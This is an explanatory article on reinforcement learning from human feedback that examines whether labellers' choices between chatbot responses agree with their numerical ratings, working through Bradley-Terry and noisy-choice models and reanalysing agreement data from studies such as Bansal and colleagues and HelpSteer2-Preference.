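# Is the output people choose the one they rate highest? Agreement between human choices and ratings in reward-model training

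## Choices, ratings and the reward model they train

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, apply it after a model has learned to write fluent text. The model produces several answers, or *responses*, to one request, or *prompt*. People called *labellers*, who are paid or taking part in a study, judge the responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they liked.

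Labellers can judge responses by choosing between them or by rating them. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows two chatbots' responses to the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." Poem A has eight lines in neat rhymed couplets about a fish who stays hopeful despite her small bowl. Poem B rhymes only occasionally and plays on the fish's three-second memory, which makes every lap of the bowl feel new. A labeller who is asked which poem is better makes a *choice*, picking one response out of two or more shown together. A labeller who is asked to score a poem on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, gives a *rating*, and can do so without seeing the other poem.

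Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and choices from labellers. For ratings, labellers scored each response on its own from 1 to 7. For choices, they compared a pair and answered "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". The instructions for both tasks named the same criteria (accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and the labeller's own judgment), so the two tasks nominally measured the same thing.

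A *ranking* orders several responses from best to worst, so it contains a choice between every two of them. A *tie* is either two equal ratings or, where the interface allows it, an answer of "equally good". A *preference pair* is one training example that records that response X is better than response Y for the same prompt.

### From labels to scores

Training requires scores for far more responses than labellers can judge. Engineers therefore use human labels to train a *reward model*, which scores any response in the labellers' place.

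*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a system that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 hired contractors judged the same responses in two formats. A contractor first saw the responses to a prompt one at a time, rated the overall quality of each from 1 to 7, and answered some yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response gave harmful advice. The contractor then saw all four to nine responses together and ranked them. The instructions encouraged ties where two responses seemed about equally good. Without ties, a ranking of four responses gives six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the remaining pairs, which came from about 33,000 prompts. They did not train it on the 1-to-7 ratings, which they used to evaluate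 finished models.

To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number.

To fit such numbers to choices, engineers need a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

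P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the latent scores of the two responses, unobserved values that the formula assumes underlie the labeller's choice. The reward model estimates these scores. Suppose it gives poem A a score of 2 and poem B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a labeller chooses A is 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and the correction to the two scores is larger in the second case. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 per cent, so choices alone do not determine where zero lies on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves, by shifting all scores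 so that the demonstration answers written by labellers averaged zero.

A rating is already a number, so the reward model can learn to predict it directly. The basic loss is the squared error, (predicted rating − actual rating)², averaged over all rated responses. Bansal and colleagues first rescale the ratings to lie between 0 and 1 and limit the model's output to the same range. If the rescaling sends 1 to 0 and 7 to 1, a rating of 6 becomes 0.83. A prediction of 0.73 then gives a loss of 0.01, while a prediction of 0.33 gives a loss of 0.25. The loss is calculated for each response without comparing it to another, and the model's score estimates where on the 1-to-7 scale a labeller would place that response.

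### From scores to a different language model

The simplest use of a reward model does not change the language model. In best-of-n sampling, which Bansal and colleagues use, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores affects this choice, so a reward model that orders the responses correctly would select the same one even if the distances between its scores were quite wrong.

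Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. Left to run freely, this process could lead to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores mean little. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

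R = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

The term r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_old are the probabilities of the summary under the adjusted and the original language model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty and set β to 0.02. At that value, a response that is a hundred times as probable under the adjusted model as under the original loses about 0.09 from its score. The size of the differences between scores now matters, because a gain in score has to exceed the penalty. So it matters whether the scores a reward model learns from choices are the same size as the ratings the labellers would have given.

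### Why early work asked for comparisons

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), early methods such as TAMER (2009) learned directly from numerical rewards that a person gave while watching the system. In 2011, two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from comparisons between behaviours instead, and modern RLHF developed from their work.

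*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to systems that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. If they called the clips equally good, the researchers recorded half a vote for each. If they called them impossible to compare, the researchers dropped the pair. The researchers said they used comparisons because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. They thought this was especially true of the robot tasks and of new behaviours, such as a backflip, that had no reward function.

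Christiano and colleagues compared reward models trained on comparisons with reward models trained on scores, but the experiment used no human scores. A program that knew the true reward of every clip supplied either comparisons or the rewards themselves. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The researchers attributed this to the rewards varying widely in size, which makes squared-error fitting difficult. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The result favours comparisons for training reward models in some settings, but the experiment did not test whether people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate.

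Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured how consistently people rate and choose, and found a smaller gap than the standard argument implies. Sixteen students rated 800 machine translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose between the same translations in pairs. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Correcting for each person's habit of scoring high or low raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers somewhat better when choosing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. A reward model trained on the corrected ratings also tracked translation quality, as measured by an automatic error metric, more closely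 than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices. The study is small and covers a single task, but it shows that the superiority of comparisons was still an open empirical question when they were becoming the norm.

A more recent study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), partly supports the older intuition. Labellers who compared images or designs in pairs agreed more closely on their order than labellers who scored them one at a time.

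The single scores differed mostly in how people used the scale. Labellers' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the two ends of the five-point scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

Such differences make it risky to pool ratings from many people, since one person's 4 may be another's 3. But a labeller who scores everything low can still give the better response the higher number, because severity lowers both ratings without changing their order. The historical case for comparisons is therefore mostly about how well labellers agree with one another and with themselves over time. It leaves open whether one labeller's choices and ratings favour the same response.

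### What each format leaves out

A choice shows which response a labeller prefers, but not how good that response is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown. Every response may be wrong, and the labeller can still pick the least wrong. Kreutzer and colleagues note that when a labeller declares no preference between two translations, the tie does not show whether both are excellent or both are poor. A plain choice also does not show how much better the chosen response is. Some interfaces ask for this on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the answer to a bare preference before they train the reward model.

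A rating records a level, so it allows comparison across prompts, for example between a poem and a recipe. But ratings are coarse. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, about 80 per cent of responses received more than 4 out of 7, so most responses shared just three scores. A labeller who sees a slight difference between two responses that both deserve a 6 cannot record it with ratings, but can by choosing one. Ratings can require fewer judgements, since five responses to a prompt need five ratings, but ten choices if every pair is compared.

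Developers convert freely between ratings and choices. Lambert describes a simple way to make preference pairs from ratings: take the highest-rated response to a prompt and pair it with a randomly selected lower-rated one. Converting choices into numbers is even more common, since most reward models learn from choices and then output a number for each response, which is easy to read as a measure of its quality.

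If a labeller picks a response, can we infer that they would also rate it highest? Suppose a labeller picks poem A over poem B. They might rate A a 5 and B a 4, but the choice is equally compatible with a 6 for each, and it doesn't rule out a 5 for A and a 6 for B.

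## What a choice is assumed to say about scores

Developers usually take the choice of poem A over poem B to mean that A has the higher score. This can mean three different things. A may have the higher rating by definition, because whoever built the dataset worked out the choice from the ratings. A may have the higher latent score in the Bradley-Terry model. Or developers may be predicting that the labeller would have given A the higher rating if asked to rate both poems.

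Some datasets derive choices from ratings instead of asking people to choose. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of images that record the direction of light as well as its brightness, counted the higher-rated image of each pair as preferred and split the vote when the ratings were equal. It used real comparisons only for pairs that the ratings left ambiguous. Lambert's recipe for making preference pairs from ratings does much the same for language models, and PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, also codes its chosen responses from ratings. Because a choice derived this way can never go to the lower-rated response, perfect agreement in such data comes from the way the dataset was built and is not evidence about labellers.

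The claim about latent scores depends on what a latent score is. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose an option, liking it more, or a considered judgment in its favour. They also contrast two views of the functions that represent preferences as numbers. On the first, a score only summarises choices, so A's score is higher only in the sense that the labeller tends to pick A. On the second, the score exists before the choice and produces it, which is how they describe the assumption behind RLHF. The first view implies nothing about ratings, and the second predicts them only with the further assumption that the score produces ratings as well as choices.

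Some pairs may have no order, because a person may find neither option better and still not find them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedoms. A labeller choosing between a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one could be in the same position, and an interface without a tie option would record a preference anyway.

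### Strict and noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, stated the assumption about latent scores in a general form. They were interested in robots that infer what people want from what people do. They proposed treating many kinds of human behaviour as a *reward-rational choice*, a pick from a set of options that at least approximately maximises reward. The set can be implicit: a person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the options are "off" and doing nothing. In a comparison the set is explicit, because the person sees the options. If the person never makes a mistake, the choice satisfies

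r(chosen) ≥ r(c) for every option c in the set C

Here r is the reward, which for a language model's response is its latent score. The inequality allows ties and does not involve ratings.

People do make mistakes, so Jeon and colleagues treat this strict form as the limit of a noisy one:

P(chosen) = exp(β · r(chosen)) / Σ exp(β · r(c)), summed over every c in C

The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably people choose higher-scoring options. It is different from the β that sets the drift penalty in reinforcement learning. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

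Suppose a labeller sees three responses with latent scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and β is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by the total gives choice probabilities of about 57, 35 and 8 per cent. The best response therefore loses 43 per cent of the time, even though the labeller's underlying scores never change. A larger β makes this rarer:

| β | Response scored 2 | Response scored 1.5 | Response scored 0 |
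|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | under 0.01% |

As β goes to infinity, the labeller always chooses the best response and the strict inequality holds. When β is zero, the labeller picks at random, and when it is negative, the labeller favours worse responses.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall. The noisy formula describes the one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing else about how the person chooses. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. In the example, β = 1 gives an average score of 1.67, which is 0.33 below the best response, while random picking averages 0.83 below it.

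Setting β to 1 fixes the unit in which the scores are measured and implies nothing about the labellers, because doubling every score and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, prove that this also holds for a model that includes ratings as well as comparisons. The labels cannot determine both the scale of the scores and the judges' precision, so the analyst has to fix one of them.

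Using a single β for a whole dataset means assuming that every comparison is equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, drop this assumption. They use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped each answer, and they lower β where bias seems more likely. They report that this made the trained models less likely to prefer biased responses, although they simulated the biased labels. One of their examples shows a limit of the noisy formula. Told about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. They must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Under the formula, with two options and any positive β, people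 choose the better one more than half the time, so noise alone cannot produce a majority for the worse one. Lowering β gives such answers less weight in training but doesn't reverse them.

*Random-utility models* place the noise in the labeller's impression of each response, which is the response's latent score plus a random disturbance. The labeller always picks the response that seems best at that moment. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that this gives exactly the noisy formula if the disturbances are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. The paper uses the disturbances to represent differences in taste between people, but the same mathematics fits one person's changing impressions. A rating based on the same impression as the choice would agree with it, but a rating based on a new impression might not.

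### One score behind both labels

Researchers who study image quality often assume that ratings and comparisons both reflect a single score. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) states that rating and comparison experiments are different ways to recover the same latent variable. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed videos, also combines ratings and comparisons on this assumption, using the Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons.

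Goldberger and Rudi show how this account can also cover ratings. Their evaluators compare two items or give one item a thumbs up or down. A comparison depends on the difference between the two items' scores. A thumbs up depends on the difference between one item's score and an internal threshold, so a rating is also a comparison, with the threshold in place of a second item. The two formats have separate noise levels, and the noise in a rating includes uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Goldberger and Rudi cite 2020 work by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues as showing that a model with one latent score can fit human data well, as long as it allows the two formats to differ in precision.

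A simple version of this model gives a baseline for how often choices and ratings should agree. If response A's latent score is d points higher than response B's, the labeller chooses A with the Bradley-Terry probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Each rating equals the latent score plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation of √2. Thurstone's model of comparison, which *Technical Report on Visual Quality Assessment for Frame Interpolation* (2019) sets out, gives the chance that one normally distributed quantity exceeds another, and here the chance that A gets the higher rating is

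q = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The choice and the ratings agree in direction if both favour A or both favour B, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For a gap of 0.5, p is 0.62 and q is 0.64. Both labels favour A about 40 per cent of the time and both favour B about 14 per cent of the time. After rounding, the total is 53 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. Larger gaps raise it:

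| Latent gap | Chooses A | Rates A higher | Choice and ratings agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 64% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 76% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 94% |

The labeller in this table uses the same opinion of each response for both tasks, yet chooses the response they rate lower in almost half of the close pairs. Disagreement between choices and ratings therefore does not by itself rule out a common score behind both. The figures depend on the assumed noise. Raising the standard deviation of each rating's noise from 1 to 2 lowers agreement at a gap of 2 from 82 to 70 per cent.

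With more responses, the chosen one must be rated above more alternatives to receive the highest rating. If the ratings of the three responses scored 2, 1.5 and 0 have the same noise, with a standard deviation of 1, those responses receive the highest rating about 62, 35 and 3 per cent of the time, respectively. The chosen response is also the top-rated one in about 48 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent if the labeller chose at random.

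Real rating scales have steps, which adds ties. *Strict agreement* means that the chosen response has a higher rating than every response it was chosen over. *Weak agreement* means that no rejected response has a higher rating than the chosen one, so it includes ties. A *reversal* means that at least one rejected response has a higher rating. If the labeller in the baseline rounds each rating to a whole number, a gap of 0.5 gives about 40 per cent strict agreement, 26 per cent ties and 34 per cent reversals. At a gap of 2, the figures are about 75, 11 and 14 per cent. Agreement on the close pairs is therefore about 40 per cent if ties are excluded and 66 per cent if they are included.

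Only a pattern that noise cannot produce is evidence against a common score. In the baseline, the better response wins more often than not in both formats. So if a labeller judged the same pair many times and usually chose A but usually rated B higher, no amount of independent noise around one score would explain it.

Researchers rarely have that many judgments of one pair, but they can compare agreement between formats with *retest agreement*, which is how often a labeller gives the same answer when shown the same item again. At a gap of 2, the baseline labeller repeats a choice 79 per cent of the time, and two rounds of ratings put the responses in the same order 86 per cent of the time. A choice agrees with a pair of ratings 82 per cent of the time, which is between the two retest figures. Agreement between formats would also fall between the retest figures in a dataset that mixed pairs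 with different gaps. If measured agreement between formats were clearly below both, the labeller would seem to be judging something different in each task. This test assumes that the noise in each judgment is independent. A labeller who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, which inflates retest agreement. One who rates and chooses within the same minute may use one impression for both, which inflates agreement between formats.

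### A choice ranks only what was shown

The strict inequality covers only the options in C. A labeller who picks one response out of four has placed it above the other three. The pick doesn't show how the labeller would order those three, or where a fifth response they never saw would rank. "Highest-rated" therefore means only highest among the responses offered, and a different sample from the same language model could have contained a better one.

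A common latent score allows conclusions about pairs that nobody compared. Goldberger and Rudi describe four items, with A chosen over B, C over D, and then B over C. The last comparison links the two pairs and suggests that A is better than D, but only if each item's score stays the same across comparisons.

Inferring scores from a choice also depends on knowing which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys a flashy, expensive pack of peanuts without noticing a plainer, cheaper pack that holds more. A robot that models the shopper as having considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

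Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulation. A simulated person crossed a 20-by-20 grid containing patches of lava, taking the best route in their choice set. A simulated robot inferred the person's goals from the route while assuming a different choice set. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward this robot got than one that knew the true set.

Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did, but mean regret varied widely. It was close to zero when the best route was in both the person's options and the robot's assumed set. It rose to 0.228 when the person lacked the best route and the robot's assumed set contained all of the person's options plus others. It reached 2.059 when the person lacked the best route and also had options that the robot had left out. In the worst cases, the person had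 only bad routes and picked the least bad, while the robot's assumed set contained that route and nothing worse. The robot then inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava, when the person wanted to avoid it.

These were simulated demonstrations, where the options are implicit. A labelling interface records what it displayed, so developers know more about the options, but the peanut problem can still occur. Suppose a labeller is shown four long responses, reads only two and picks the better one. The dataset will record that pick as beating the other three, even if the labeller would have rated one of the unread responses higher after reading it. In that case, even a perfectly rational choice fails to predict the highest rating, because the strict inequality holds only for the responses the labeller considered.

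### When another option changes the choice

The noisy formula has a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which means that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. In the example with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the best response is 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the second best. If the third response is removed, the probabilities become 62 and 38 per cent, and the ratio is still 1.65.

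Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences about text violate this rule because many responses are nearly equivalent. Suppose people are asked to name their favourite pet, and half choose "dog" and half choose "cat". If "feline" is added as an option, "dog" should still get 50 per cent of the choices, while "cat" and "feline" get 25 per cent each. The formula gives all three words equal scores, so it predicts a third of the choices for each.

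Near-duplicates can also reverse the order of the scores that a reward model learns. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of response and 40 per cent prefer another. Each choice set holds two equivalent responses of the more popular kind and one of the less popular kind. The majority splits evenly between its two, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The noisy formula, fitted to these shares, scores the less popular response highest, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With only one response of each kind, the shares would be 60 and 40 per cent, and the formula would score the more popular kind higher by about 0.41. Every person obeys the strict inequality, since each picks a response they consider best. The error comes from pooling their choices under a formula that treats near-copies as unrelated options.

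The researchers reproduced the reversal with a trained reward model. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with concise responses from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also acted as the labeller, and it picked a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model predicted about 70 per cent of choices in test pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's responses higher. When it was trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent and it favoured GPT-3.5. As before, the three similar responses split 70 per cent of the choices, so each got about 23 per cent, less than the 30 per cent that went to the single GPT-3.5 response. The experiment shows that the training method can fail in this way, but it used one prompt and no human labellers, so it cannot show how often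 human data cause the failure.

Breaking such a choice into preference pairs does not remove the problem. If 40 per cent of people choose the response of the less popular kind and 30 per cent choose each of the two responses of the popular kind, pairs comparing the first response with either of the others will still favour the first. A full ranking would remove the problem in this example, because the 60 per cent majority would place both of their preferred responses above the third. The full rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT therefore contain information that a single pick from the same list would not.

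Besides splitting votes, context can reverse which of two options people prefer. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) describes one such case, the compromise effect. Offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20, people tend to choose the good one. Offered the good one for $15, the excellent one for $20 and an outstanding one for $25, they tend to choose the excellent one. No fixed pair of scores for the good and excellent products can produce both results through the noisy formula, because the product with the higher score would be the likelier choice of the two in each set. If a person then rated these two products one at a time, the ratings could match the choice from at most one of the sets.

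## How often the chosen response is rated highest

When one group of labellers chose between paired chatbot responses and another group rated the same responses, the chosen response had the higher rating in about 40 per cent of pairs, an equal rating in another 40 per cent, and the lower rating in about 20 per cent. These percentages follow from the human data of Bansal and colleagues, whose abstract reports 60 per cent disagreement between ratings and choices. In two later datasets, the same people both chose and rated responses, but neither dataset's paper reports how often a labeller chose the response they had rated lower.

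### Ratings and choices from different people

In Bansal and colleagues' study, both responses in each pair came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023 that wrote five answers to each prompt. The responses averaged about 50 words, so many pairs were probably hard to tell apart. The researchers drew 500 pairs at random. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made a choice for each pair, and four rated each of the 1,000 responses, giving 2,000 choices and 4,000 ratings. The researchers asked labellers to use the answer "equally good/bad" sparingly when choosing.

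The comparison uses combined labels from three of the four labellers. The majority decided the choice, with a random draw if the three labellers all gave different answers. The researchers averaged the three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. Rounding can hide a difference, since averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5. It can also exaggerate one, since 5.33 and 5.67 become 5 and 6.

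The results, as shares of the 500 pairs, were:

| Labellers chose | Ratings equal | Response 1 rated higher | Response 2 rated higher | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ("equal") | 13.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| Response 1 | 12.4% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| Response 2 | 15.1% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 37.1% |
| All pairs | 40.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 100% |

Ratings and choices agree in 40.6 per cent of pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2). They disagree in the other 59.4 per cent, which the abstract rounds to 60. Most of these disagreements involve a tie in either the ratings or the choices, but not both. In 27.5 per cent of pairs, labellers chose a response although the ratings were equal, and in 17.5 per cent they called the responses equal although the ratings differed. In 14.2 per cent of pairs, less than a quarter of the disagreements, labellers chose the response with the lower rating.

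A developer who trains on choices usually drops the pairs where the answer was "equal", which leaves 69 per cent of the pairs. The split for these pairs is below, next to the split expected from the same totals if ratings and choices were independent.

| The chosen response's rating was | Observed | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Higher (strict agreement) | 39.6% | 29.6% |
| Equal (tie) | 39.9% | 40.8% |
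| Lower (reversal) | 20.6% | 29.5% |

Weak agreement, which counts ties as agreement, is therefore about 79 per cent, but it would be about 70 per cent even if the choices and ratings were unrelated. Strict agreement is ten points higher than it would be for unrelated labels and reversals are nine points lower, so the choices do carry information about the ratings. The share of ties is almost the same. With about 345 pairs in this group, sampling error is about plus or minus five points for strict agreement and four for reversals.

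An answer of "equal" is even less informative. When labellers chose it, the ratings were equal 43 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent across all pairs.

Across all 500 pairs, the labels matched in 40.6 per cent of cases. This is not far above the 33 per cent expected by chance if the labels were unrelated (0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.11.

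Agreement looks much higher when all ties are left out. Where the choice and the ratings both favoured one response, they favoured the same one 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. A common score plus ordinary noise could produce a figure of this size, since one labeller reaches 62 per cent at a latent gap of 1 in the baseline with a single latent score. But the 66 per cent covers only four pairs in ten, and these are probably the easier ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent across well-sampled comparisons, rising to 21.1 per cent where people were almost evenly split between the two sides.

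### Does the 60 per cent show people contradicting themselves?

The appendix to Bansal and colleagues' study reports that 13 of the 26 workers gave ratings and the other 13 made choices. The 60 per cent figure therefore compares one group's ratings with another group's choices, and it cannot show how often one labeller's ratings and choices conflict. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* nevertheless cites the result as disagreement between ratings and choices "even when collected from the same annotators".

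Bansal and colleagues also measured how much people disagree when they all use the same format. They compared the fourth labeller's choice with the majority choice of the other three, giving one point for a match and half a point when only one side said "equal". The score was 62.7 per cent. Scoring their table of ratings against choices in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1 per cent. The choosers therefore agreed with a separate panel's ratings about as well as they agreed with one more chooser.

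This comparison favours the ratings somewhat, because they combine three people's judgments while the extra choice came from one. The half points also raise the score, so that even unrelated ratings and choices with the totals above would score 56 per cent. Even so, much of the reported inconsistency looks like ordinary disagreement between different people judging similar responses. Even two sets of ratings disagreed in 58 per cent of pairs when labellers gave one of the sets with the two responses side by side.

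In a smaller exercise, labellers explained their answers, and one pair of responses shows how a reversal between panels can arise. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, built around the word "peeling", and set a long list of rules that neither response fully followed. Two of the three choosers picked the second response and one picked the first. The raters scored the first response 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. The combined data show a clear reversal, but no labeller contradicted themselves, because none gave both a choice and a rating.

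Reversals were more common where the ratings were close. When ratings and choice favoured the same response, the average rating gap was 1.58 points. When they favoured different responses, it was 1.28, almost the same as the 1.29 for pairs that the choosers called equal. The choosers were also more divided on the pairs where ratings and choice disagreed. The overall result changed little when the researchers combined different sets of three labellers. Across four repeats with different random sets, the standard deviation was 1.6 percentage points.

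A single judge can also produce ratings and choices that match at close to the chance rate when the scale is coarse and the responses are alike. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, give both kinds of label for about 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and choices matched in 42 per cent of them, and unrelated labels would have matched in 38 per cent. (The paper's introduction swaps the human and AI figures.) When GPT-3.5-Turbo chose a response, it rated that response higher than the other 27 per cent of the time, equal 56 per cent and lower 17 per cent. It gave most responses a 5 or a 6, which explains many of the ties. This is evidence about one AI model, and people might be more consistent with themselves.

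### Rating two responses and then choosing

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same labellers rate two responses to a prompt and choose between them in one sitting. Each labeller first rated both responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, which is scored from 0 to 4 in the dataset. The labeller then picked one of seven options. Six were for one response being slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the seventh was for neither being valid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted labellers to look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair.

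The researchers scored each choice from −3 to 3 and combined the scores for each pair of responses. The combined score had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The ratings differed by one point in 58 per cent of pairs where one response was judged slightly better, and by three or four points in 93 per cent of pairs where one was judged much better.

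A correlation does not show how often the chosen response had the higher rating. The paper gives no table of that, but its percentages are enough to reconstruct most of one. One response had the higher helpfulness rating in 73.2 per cent of pairs, and the combined choice favoured one response in 78.1 per cent. Where the ratings were equal, 45.5 per cent of pairs still had an overall preference. Together these figures give, up to rounding:

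| Helpfulness ratings | Overall preference | No overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 65.8% | 7.4% |
| Equal | 12.2% | 14.6% |

Among pairs with an overall preference, the ratings were equal in about 16 per cent and different in about 84 per cent. Ties were far more common in Bansal and colleagues' data, at 40 per cent. The 84 per cent includes both pairs where the chosen response was rated higher and pairs where it was rated lower, and Wang and colleagues do not separate them.

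The correlation of 0.9024 limits how common reversals can be. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.72. If the rating differences have about the same spread, the average squared distance between a pair's preference score and its rating difference is roughly 2 × 1.72² × (1 − 0.9024), or 0.58. In a reversal the two numbers are at least 2 apart, for instance −1 and +1, so the squared distance is at least 4. Pairs where only one of the numbers is zero make up almost 20 per cent of the data and contribute at least 0.20 to the average. With the remaining 0.38, reversals can make up at most 9 or 10 per cent of all pairs, or about 12 per cent of those with an overall preference. The real figure is probably well below that, because the two numbers often differ in size even when they favour the same response, and those differences also add to the average.

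Reversals were rarer here than the 21 per cent in Bansal and colleagues' data. Using the same labellers for both tasks may have contributed, but asking for the choice right after the ratings would raise agreement in any case. A labeller who has just given response 1 a 4 and response 2 a 2 would have to contradict those ratings to choose response 2. A careful labeller might do so after a second look, but one who wants to seem consistent or finish quickly can base the choice on the ratings. Both labels may also rest on a single impression of each response.

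The order of the responses could have had a similar effect. The combined choice favoured the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. The helpfulness ratings favoured the second in 39.3 per cent and the first in 33.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that labellers favoured the response they read last. If labellers did favour the last response, that bias affected both their choices and their ratings, so some of the agreement between the two is unrelated to quality.

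Averaging the labels hides whether individual labellers chose the response they rated higher. Suppose three labellers all rate response A one point above response B, but two choose A as slightly better and the third chooses B as slightly better. Their choices average to a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the pair counts as having no overall preference and the third labeller's reversal is lost. Wang and colleagues think that disagreement between labellers explains most of the 7.4 per cent of pairs with different ratings but no preference. If one labeller rates A higher but chooses B, and another rates B higher but chooses A, both averages can come out level, so the ratings and choices seem to agree perfectly. The researchers also dropped the tenth of pairs on which labellers' choices differed most.

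Wang and colleagues take the preferences between equally rated responses as a sign that choices can reveal differences too small to show on a five-point scale. That is plausible, but the 45.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A pair with three labellers counts as having a slight preference only if all three chose the same side, which would happen 25 per cent of the time if they chose at random. Where four labellers judged a pair, the researchers kept the three most similar answers, so random choices would produce a preference 62.5 per cent of the time. With five labellers, random choices would always produce one.

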